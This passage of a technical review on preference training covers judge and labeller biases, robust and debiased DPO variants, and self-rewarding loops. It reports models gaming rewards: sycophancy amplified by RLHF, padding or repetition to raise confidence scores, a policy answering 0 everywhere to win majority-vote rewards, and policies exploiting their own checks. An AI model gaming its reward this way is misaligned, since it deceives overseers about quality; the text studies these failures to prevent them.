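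Collecting more labels reduces the random error in the estimate but not the labeller's bias. When two responses are equally good, an unbiased labeller would prefer the bulleted one 50% of the time. The biased labeller would prefer it about 62% of the time, with a standard error of 5 percentage points over 100 comparisons and half a point over 10,000.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a more general condition. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. For a prompt that implies a false belief, let a be the probability that the starting policy agrees with it. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over responses that agree, and m₀ the average over responses that do not. At the ideal optimum, the probability of agreeing changes by

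$$\frac{a(1-a)(m_1 - m_0)}{a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0}$$

Sycophancy therefore increases whenever m₁ is greater than m₀. Both are averages of exponentials, so a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can make m₁ greater even if corrections typically receive higher rewards. The factor a(1 − a) keeps the increase small when the starting policy almost never agrees. If it agrees once in a million responses, the bonus in the example above raises the rate only to about once in 6,700. In Shapira and colleagues' computational experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and changed the policy's behaviour in every configuration.

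### Biases measured in judges and people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared model and human biases on the same pairs. They had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one trait, then rewrite them again without it, so that the two versions differed mainly in that trait. Four reward models and three prompted judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between the versions. Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per trait.

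The prompted judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about 50% of the time. If two responses are otherwise equal, an 80% preference rate corresponds to a bonus of 1.39 for sycophancy, nearly three times the bonus in the bullet-point example.

The models preferred list formatting in 89.5% of pairs. The reward models chose lists about as often as people did and disagreed with the human majority on only 12.6% of pairs. The preference for longer responses was weaker, at 60.1%, but length and vagueness were the two traits on which the prompted judges differed most from people. On vague responses and those full of jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

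Similar overall rates can hide disagreement about individual pairs. The reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of those pairs.

Some of these biases may have come from people. In a sample of the reward models' training data, which Bharadwaj and colleagues treat as human preferences, the structured response was chosen in 65.5% of pairs where only one response had structure. The jargon-heavy response was chosen in 54.4% of comparable pairs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier evidence that human preference data favour responses that match the user's views. This does not necessarily conflict with the 50% figure for sycophancy, because people may like agreement but dislike flattery as blatant as that in some of the rewritten examples. The reward models seem to have amplified the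 biases in their training data. On the controlled pairs, the traits had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

Newer judges have different biases. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models favoured longer responses, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. Claude and GPT-4o penalised padding but still preferred a complete answer to a truncated one. The Gemini and Llama judges favoured length regardless of content. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that recent judges of combined text and images varied widely in their sensitivity to response order, and that length was a bigger problem than order.

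Position bias is easier to neutralise than the others. If the developer randomises the order of the responses, the bias acts like random error, because the policy cannot control where its response appears. It becomes systematic if the developer always lists one model's responses first, since the labels then favour that model's style. Comparable measurements of position bias in human raters are scarce.

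*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over other models'. The judges in *MM-JudgeBias* tended to give their own responses higher scores, but in *Judging the Judges*, judges choosing between Gemini and Claude responses did not consistently favour their own family. Human annotators rarely judge their own writing, so they have no close equivalent of this bias. Self-preference matters most when the judge also wrote some of the candidates, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback.

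### Losses that allow for random flips

Two variants of DPO, conservative DPO and robust DPO, assume that the labeller flips labels at a known rate ε. *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) traces conservative DPO to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell and robust DPO to a 2024 paper by Chowdhury and colleagues. Conservative DPO uses the soft-label loss with every label set to 1 − ε. With ε at 0.2, the loss on a pair is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 1.39, so a single label cannot widen the gap indefinitely. But the loss does not undo the flips. In the earlier example, where the better response won 74% of the labels, smoothing lowers the effective rate to 64% and the learned gap from 1.05 to 0.59.

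Robust DPO does undo them, on average. Writing d for the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rob}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-d)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This converts the 74% back to (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9, which restores the original gap of 2.20. However, it makes training less stable, because the loss on a single labelled pair has no minimum and keeps falling as the gap widens.

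Robust DPO also depends on setting ε correctly. If the real flip rate were 0.1, the better response would win 82% of the labels, and a correction that assumed 0.2 would turn that 82% into an impossible 103%. The loss would then push the responses apart without limit.

Neither robust nor conservative DPO can distinguish a real preference from a systematic bias. Suppose the labeller makes no random errors but picks the bulleted version of equally good responses 62% of the time. With the assumed flip rate ε at 0.2, robust DPO raises the learned bonus for bullets from 0.5 to 0.87. Conservative DPO lowers it to 0.30 but shrinks real preferences as well. Pham and colleagues describe a third approach, distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares the policy for unfavourable data instead of assuming a particular flip rate. It also lacks trusted labels for measuring a judge's bias.

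### Correcting a bias that the developer can name

A developer who knows which trait a labeller overrates can add pairs in which the response with that trait is rejected. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had the trait, rewrote the rejected response to exaggerate it, and kept the original chosen response. Fine-tuning reward models on these pairs reduced their disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5% and barely changed their scores on a general benchmark.

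Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 percentage points. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not preferred either of these traits more often than people did, so the extra pairs overcorrected. Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level. Both methods require the developer to identify the trait and detect it reliably.

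### Correcting a judge with a human sample

A set of pairs with both human and model labels can reveal biases that nobody has named. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use such a set in Debiased DPO (DDPO). Let ℓ(z) be the DPO loss on a pair with label z. With ẑ for the judge's label and z for the person's, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DDPO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{model-labelled}} \ell(\hat z) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}} w\,\big[\ell(\hat z) - \ell(z)\big]$$

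The first term is ordinary DPO on the judge's labels, and the second estimates how much those labels distort the loss. When the judge and the person agree, the bracket is zero. When they disagree, it equals the implicit reward of the response the person preferred minus that of the other response. Subtracting it pushes the policy towards the person's choice, and this push does not weaken as the difference between the two rewards grows.

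The precision of the correction depends on how many relevant pairs humans have labelled. Suppose the judge favours bullet points by 12 percentage points more than people do, and the two disagree on 40% of the relevant pairs. With 200 such pairs, the estimated bias has a standard error of about 4 points. With 20 pairs, the standard error is about 14 points, which is larger than the bias. A small sample can therefore correct only biases that affect many of its pairs.

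The weight w adjusts for human-labelled responses that came from a different model than the judge-labelled ones. It is the probability of both responses under the model that wrote the judge-labelled data, divided by their probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled data. This ratio can become extreme for long texts. If every token is 2% more probable under the first model, the weight for two 200-token responses is more than 2,700. A developer can avoid the problem by drawing the human-labelled sample at random from the same pool as the judge-labelled data, which makes every weight 1.

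The guarantee for DDPO also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy can represent people's reward function, and that the reference model gives no relevant response a probability near zero. A judge that agrees with people more often reduces the number of human labels required. Halving its rate of disagreement has the same effect as doubling the human sample in the part of the error bound that depends on that sample.

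In their main simulation, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random and then restored the correct labels for 20% of the pairs. This left about a third of the labels wrong, and they trained a policy on this data with ordinary DPO. In a separate experiment, the errors came from a model judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and labels from a larger Qwen3 model took the place of human labels. The policies were versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

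| Task | Source of errors | DPO on the mixture | DDPO | DPO on correct labels only | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue | Random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue | Weak judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

The figures are win rates at a low sampling temperature. GPT-4o-mini judged the first two rows and the larger Qwen3 model judged the third.

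The first two rows test random error, not bias, despite the paper's title. The weak judge disagreed with the larger model on 38% of pairs, close to the 40% flip rate, yet DDPO closed much less of the gap with the judge's labels. This fits the expectation that patterned errors are harder to correct, though the experiments also differed in their responses and evaluators. Xia and colleagues did not compare DDPO with DPO trained only on the correctly labelled fifth, so we cannot tell from the results how much the unreliable labels contributed. They also did not test robust DPO, which suits random flips.

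A debiased form of IPO does not assume Bradley-Terry. Its error depends on the judge's error multiplied by the error in estimating which model wrote the human-labelled responses, so either can be moderately large if the other is small. The method must generate new responses during training. On summaries with randomly flipped preference labels, it raised IPO's win rate from 66.2% to 71.7%, compared with 85.3% for IPO on correct labels.

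### Debiased DPO for images

Pham and colleagues apply nearly the same correction to diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step. DeDPO trains on the judge's label ẑ for pairs that no person has seen. For the n pairs with a human label z, it replaces the label with

$$\hat z + \frac{n+N}{n}\,(z - \hat z)$$

where N is the number of pairs without one. When people have labelled a quarter of the data, the multiplier is 4. Suppose the judge gives an image a soft label of 0.7. The target is 1.9 if the person picks that image and −2.1 if they pick the other. Neither is a possible probability, but if people choose the image 70% of the time, the targets average 0.7. The loss is therefore correct on average however bad the judge is, provided that the human sample is random. The judge should also not have trained on those human labels, since it might then reproduce them and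 leave nothing to correct.

The experiments used 5,000 pairs and two versions of the image model Stable Diffusion. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL agreed with human labels on about 80% of pairs. CLIP, an older model that matches images to text, agreed on about 50%, which is no better than chance. PickScore is an automatic measure of human preference.

| Training labels | PickScore, SD 1.5 | PickScore, SDXL |
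|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| DPO, 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |
| DPO, 1,250 human and 3,750 Qwen | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| DeDPO, 1,250 human and 3,750 Qwen | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| DeDPO, 1,250 human and 3,750 CLIP | 21.90 | 22.57 |

With Qwen's labels, DeDPO matched DPO trained on four times as many human labels. The CLIP results complicate this finding. CLIP's uninformative labels added nothing on SDXL, as the theory predicts, but on SD 1.5 they helped almost as much as Qwen's. Either the differences on SD 1.5 are noise, or something other than the information in the labels caused the gain. Matching full human labelling can also be easy, because more human labels don't always improve DPO. On a second dataset, quadrupling the human labels left SD 1.5's PickScore under DPO unchanged at 21.61.

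Gemini 2.5 Flash compared SDXL images for 200 prompts. It preferred the DeDPO model's images in about 57% of cases and those of the model trained entirely on human labels in 27% to 31%. The two image models had almost identical PickScores, so Gemini may share some of Qwen's preferences. Human votes would be a better test.

Pham and colleagues also increased the number of model-labelled pairs while keeping about 1,200 human labels. Ordinary DPO peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 model-labelled pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. DeDPO stayed between 21.89 and 21.96 at the dataset sizes they report. The differences are small but consistent with the argument that more labels from a biased judge do not remove its bias.

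### Errors that people and judges share

Both debiasing methods treat the human label as the truth. If a person and a judge make the same mistake, their labels match and the correction is zero.

Agreement rates don't reveal such errors either. Two labellers who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of pairs if their errors are independent, as in the earlier example, but on every pair if their errors always coincide. A rise in agreement may therefore mean that the judge has become more accurate, or that it has learned the annotators' mistakes. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, people and reward models disagreed least about lists, but this may be because both are biased towards a format that adds no information.

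Finding shared errors requires evidence other than preferences, such as a program's test results, an expert's check or the reference answers that Li, Xiao and colleagues used. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy using prompts that imply a belief known to be false, so a developer can measure it without asking raters which answer they like.

Questions of value have no reference answer. Liu, Shi and Sun argue that the developer first has to decide whose preferences to estimate: the average person's, a particular group's, each individual's, or some compromise. A judge that closely matches the average annotator may still misjudge what the model's users prefer.

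A judge's preferences can also differ from the developer's on a small but important class of prompts. Suppose 2% of prompts should be refused, and the judge always prefers the response that complies. If the judge matches careful human labels on 80% of the other pairs, its overall agreement is 78.4%. An audit of 500 random pairs would include about ten of these prompts, and the 1.6-point drop in agreement would be smaller than the audit's standard error. To detect the problem, the developer would have to sample such prompts deliberately.

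Annotators may not share the developer's aims. If Anthropic's early harmlessness labels rewarded evasive answers, a judge that followed Bai and colleagues' written principles more closely could have agreed with those labels less often.

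## Training on the model's own judgments and probabilities

After DPO training, the implicit reward can score any response, even an unlabelled one. A developer can sample several new responses to each prompt from the policy, rank them by β log(π/π_ref), and run DPO again on the best and worst. The same network is then both the policy and the labeller. Three studies from 2024 tested versions of this idea, with labels from an outside judge, from the policy prompted as a judge, and from the implicit reward.

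### An outside judge for fresh responses

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, used a separate language model as a judge to label responses during training. At each step, the current policy writes two responses to a prompt. The judge compares them in both orders, and the response with the higher average score is labeled as preferred. The policy then takes a gradient step on the DPO, IPO or SLiC-HF loss, and the updated policy writes the next pair. The gradient is computed as if both responses were fixed text, without accounting for the policy's role in generating them.

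Human annotators could hardly keep up with this procedure. The researchers saw a change in the policy's behaviour after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 training examples.

The policy was PaLM 2 XS, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2 L. Human raters compared the online policy with one trained by offline DPO on existing human labels. On Reddit summaries, they preferred the online policy in 64% of comparisons and the offline one in 8%, with the rest tied. The split was 59% to 20% on helpful dialogue and 60% to 4% on harmless dialogue. Online training improved IPO and SLiC-HF by similar amounts.

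These comparisons changed both the labeller and the responses, so they don't show that model labels are better than human ones. The researchers also varied the judge's size and used Gemini Pro to score the summaries.

| Judge during training | Win rate against SFT | Against offline DPO on human labels | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 82% | 36% | 50% |
| PaLM 2 S | 87% | 47% | 64% |
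| PaLM 2 L | 95% | 82% | 87% |

Online DPO only matched RLHF and lost to offline DPO when the judge was the same size as the policy. Human raters gave these three policies nearly equal grades, at 3.41, 3.38 and 3.46 out of 5. Most of the large advantage therefore came from the stronger judge. In the RLAIF study, by contrast, a labeller the same size as the policy did almost as well as the largest one after adjustment for length. The win rates in this table are not adjusted for length, and online DPO tended to produce longer responses.

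A judge weaker than the policy could still help. When PaLM 2 XS labelled responses from the larger PaLM 2 S, the trained policy beat offline DPO in 59% of comparisons on helpful dialogue. With PaLM 2 L as the judge, the policy won 89%.

When Guo and colleagues replaced the prompted judge with the reward model from their RLAIF run, online DPO won fewer than 30% of comparisons against the version with the prompted judge. Like Lee and colleagues, they suspect that the fixed reward model had become outdated. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked the judge for scores instead of pairwise choices. The scores matched human judgments more often than the choices did, and training on them produced better policies in automatic evaluations.

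### The policy prompted as its own judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model judge its own answers instead of using an outside judge. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade a response. To make the grading examples, they had a fine-tuned model write evaluations and kept those whose scores agreed with human rankings.

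A separate Llama 2 Chat model generated new prompts, and the fine-tuned model wrote four responses to each. The fine-tuned model then graded each response three times on a five-point scale, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. For each prompt, the researchers paired the responses with the highest and lowest average grades, discarding ties. They trained the model with DPO on 3,964 pairs, then repeated the process with 6,942 pairs from the improved model.

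| | After fine-tuning | After first DPO round | After second DPO round |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average response length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The policy also became a slightly better judge, although the DPO pairs contained few grading examples. The researchers suggest that it judged better because it had become better at following instructions in general. But the test set had only 541 examples, so the three-point gain is uncertain. Training on grading examples based on human rankings had a much larger effect, raising agreement from 65.1% to 78.7% before any self-training.

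The win rates are hard to interpret because responses more than doubled in length and Yuan and colleagues did not use the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2. They also judged responses to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, and ranked the models in the same order, but people can favour longer answers too. The gains were smaller in mathematics and reasoning, and they conclude that their method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

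### The log-ratio as the label

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, labelled responses without prompting a judge. Their method, DICE, starts with a policy that has already gone through DPO. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and each response gets the score

$$s(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)} - \alpha \, \ell(y)$$

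where π_t is the current policy, π_{t−1} is the model it started from in the previous round, and ℓ(y) is the response's length in characters. The developer pairs the best and worst responses, mixes these pairs with some of the original preference data and runs DPO with π_t as the new reference model.

The length penalty α matters because the log-ratio favoured long responses. Without it, chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones, so the researchers set α to bring the average difference close to zero. They compared two rounds of DICE with two other ways of continuing to train the same models.

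| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) | Zephyr 7B, round 1 | Zephyr 7B, round 2 | Llama 3 8B, round 1 | Llama 3 8B, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More DPO on the original pairs | 13.4 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 21.0 |
| Labels from the policy prompted as a judge | 15.4 | 14.1 | 20.3 | 21.8 |
| DICE | 19.0 | 20.7 | 25.1 | 27.6 |

Zephyr started at 12.7% and Llama at 18.2%. The prompted judge may have done worse because it could only give whole-number scores from 0 to 5, which often fail to separate good responses. It also had no special training in grading, unlike Yuan and colleagues' model.

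The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs of the policy's own responses, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained from the same starting model on the same data. The implicit reward may therefore be well suited to judging text from its own policy, though agreement with GPT-4o is only a rough measure of quality.

DICE still depends on labels from outside the model. Chen, Liu and colleagues describe the original data as human preferences, but they used UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 graded. DICE therefore extends what the policy learned from GPT-4's labels to new responses.

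In an idealised case, another round has the same effect as lowering β and doesn't change the ranking of the responses. Suppose the first round fits a reward perfectly and the next round's labels follow Bradley-Terry with that reward. The second round then gives the same policy as a single round with half the β, and a third round gives the same policy as a single round with a third of the β. In the earlier three-response example, the third round would raise the best response's probability to 0.970.

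In practice, training can gain more than this, because the first round never fits perfectly and the new pairs include responses that the original data lacked. Chen, Liu and colleagues think training on the policy's own responses is one of the main sources of their improvement.

### Why SimPO's score would give different labels

A developer could try the same procedure with SimPO and rank new responses by their average log-probability. But SimPO has no reference model, so a response could score high either because preference training made it more likely or because it was already likely before that training.

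Suppose the policy writes two 100-token answers. One is a stock reply whose average log-probability is −0.5 under both the policy and the reference model. The other is more specific, and preference training has raised its average from −1.1 to −0.9. With β at 0.1, the DPO log-ratio is 0 for the stock reply and 2 for the specific answer, so the specific answer becomes the chosen response. With β at 2, SimPO's score is −1.0 for the stock reply and −1.8 for the specific answer, so the stock reply is chosen instead.

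Labels based on SimPO's own score always agree with the policy's current ranking. Training on them can widen the gap between two responses' scores, but the labels contain no corrections to the ranking.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a related DPO-style procedure whose reward is the current policy's total log-probability. With β at 1 and the current policy as the reference model, the ideal update squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Three responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 move to 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105 after one update, and to 0.866, 0.112 and 0.022 after two. The calculation doesn't depend on the quality of the responses, so the worst one would have gained just as much if it had started at 0.5.

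### Confidence and agreement as rewards

Researchers have tested such rewards mostly with reinforcement learning on problems that have a definite answer. He, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 math problems with five rewards that can be computed without the correct answers (*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, March 2026).

| Reward | What it favours | How training failed |
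|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common final answer among several attempts | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Sequence probability | A high product of token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability | Likely tokens on average | Repetition |
| Negative token entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token | Repetition |

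The average log-probability is SimPO's score without the scaling factor β. Averaging removes the penalty on long responses but creates an incentive to pad them. If a 100-token answer has an average log-probability of −1.0, adding 100 repetitive tokens with an average of −0.1 raises the overall average to −0.55. The same padding would lower the total log-probability from −100 to −110. Padding is less of a risk when SimPO is trained offline, because the training pairs are fixed.

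Majority voting at first matched or exceeded training on the correct answers, but accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. Performance eventually declined under nearly every setting tried for the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of attempts, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the opposite of confidence does not solve this, since the maximum-entropy objective behind SimPO also failed in online training.

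The reward acts like the labeller's bonus for bullet points in the earlier example, because each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β at 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and then 93% over three full updates, whether or not it is correct. Actual training takes smaller steps in the same direction. When He, Zuo and colleagues trained on each of 25 problems separately, with average log-probability as the reward, the policy's most likely answer switched between correct and incorrect on only three.

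A policy can also learn to agree with itself without solving the problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that gave 0 as the final answer to unrelated science questions, in one case after its reasoning had reached the correct answer of 68.4 grams. Each attempt received the full reward because they all agreed on 0. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) warns that in writing tasks, which have no single answer, confidence rewards push models towards formulaic and less varied text.

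He, Zuo and colleagues found that training with majority voting did not collapse within 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems, but consistently collapsed on 512 or more. In another run, they chose 32 problems on which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. The policy became more confident in those wrong answers, yet its scores on two mathematics competitions improved. The gain must have come from something more general than the answers, such as a more consistent way of working.

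*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) looks for an explanation by examining whether errors across a whole batch of problems push the model in the same direction. Errors that don't may do less harm, just as random labelling errors do less harm than patterned ones. According to the paper, the conditions under which training without labels works are still unsettled.

Other changes to the reward delay the collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) bases the reward on agreement between answers to a question and to a rephrased version of it, and its accuracy stayed stable where that of plain majority voting fell sharply. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines several internal rewards so that each limits the weaknesses of the others. It ran each setting once, and it claims only that the method resists collapse.

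### What a closed loop can add

A policy that labels its own responses has no new source of facts about the world or about what people want. It can still improve if judging an answer is easier than writing one. Guo and colleagues make this argument for their weaker judge, which only had to compare two responses.

Suppose a model answers correctly 30% of the time and writes two answers to each question. One answer is right and the other wrong in 42% of pairs. If the model picks the right one in 80% of those pairs, 43% of the chosen answers are correct, compared with 17% of the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs could make correct answers more common without outside labels. If the model picked at random, both figures would be 30%.

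*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this process sharpening. A model may give its highest scores to good responses that it rarely produces, and training makes it produce them more often. The improvement depends on the scores being related to quality, and that relationship can break down when the model's confidence is used as the reward.

Not every model can judge well enough. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much models gain from checking their own answers. Small or early models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama 2 7B gained nothing from almost all methods of checking, even though they could answer some questions correctly. Larger models gained consistently when they reasoned before judging, and for some methods, the relative gain grew with pretraining compute.

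Further rounds of training also eventually stop helping. Chen, Liu and colleagues saw no continuous improvement beyond three rounds, and Yuan and colleagues stopped after two rounds of DPO and expected their gains to level off. One likely cause is that the model's answers improve faster than its judgments. Meta-Rewarding, a follow-up method reviewed in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), therefore has the model grade its own judgments as well as its answers, and trains it on both answering and judging.

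Repeated rounds can also amplify a labeller's bias. If a judge's small preference for long answers multiplies their odds by 1.5 in each round, those odds are 3.4 times as high after three rounds. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, average answer length grew by 42% in the first DPO round and 64% in the second. DICE without its length penalty or any original data raised Zephyr's length-controlled win rate only to 13.3%, compared with 18.9% when the penalty was added, so length accounted for much of what the uncorrected labels rewarded.

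Fixed written criteria may not prevent a model's judgments from drifting. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can apply the same criteria differently as training changes it. The survey suggests checking the model's scores against a fixed strong judge or held-out human labels, though researchers have yet to validate its proposed measure of this drift.

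### Signals from outside the loop

The evidence for using a stronger judge comes mainly from Guo and colleagues' summarisation runs. Offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO with PaLM 2 L as the judge continued to improve. The benefit of adding old labels is less clear. In DICE's first round on Zephyr, replacing half the new pairs with UltraFeedback pairs raised the win rate from 13.3% to 15.9% without the length penalty, but only from 18.9% to 19.0% with it. Over two rounds, an equal mixture of new and UltraFeedback pairs did better than either source alone.

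*D2PO* (2024) trains a separate model to label most pairs and keeps it up to date with new gold-standard preferences collected during training. With these updates, the labelling model remained reliable, and the method needed fewer preference labels than the alternatives.

Another safeguard is to train on problems whose answers are easy to check. He, Zuo and colleagues trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The policy checked its own solutions, which required only simple arithmetic. Its checks became less accurate around step 200, when the policy began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered, and the number of correct solutions kept rising. An instruction-tuned model improved from just above 60% accuracy to over 80%. The base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, so even an easily checked task requires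 a model that can follow the checking instructions.

Responses can grow longer even when an outside judge scores them. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates many errors in the reward, but in its experiments, responses to legal and financial questions grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit with every judge tested. Those runs had no effective KL penalty.

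Guo and colleagues controlled response length by changing the judge's instructions. Asking it to prefer helpful and very short answers reduced the average response from about 120 tokens to 40. The average grade from human raters fell from 4.08 to 3.26, only slightly above the starting model's 3.19.
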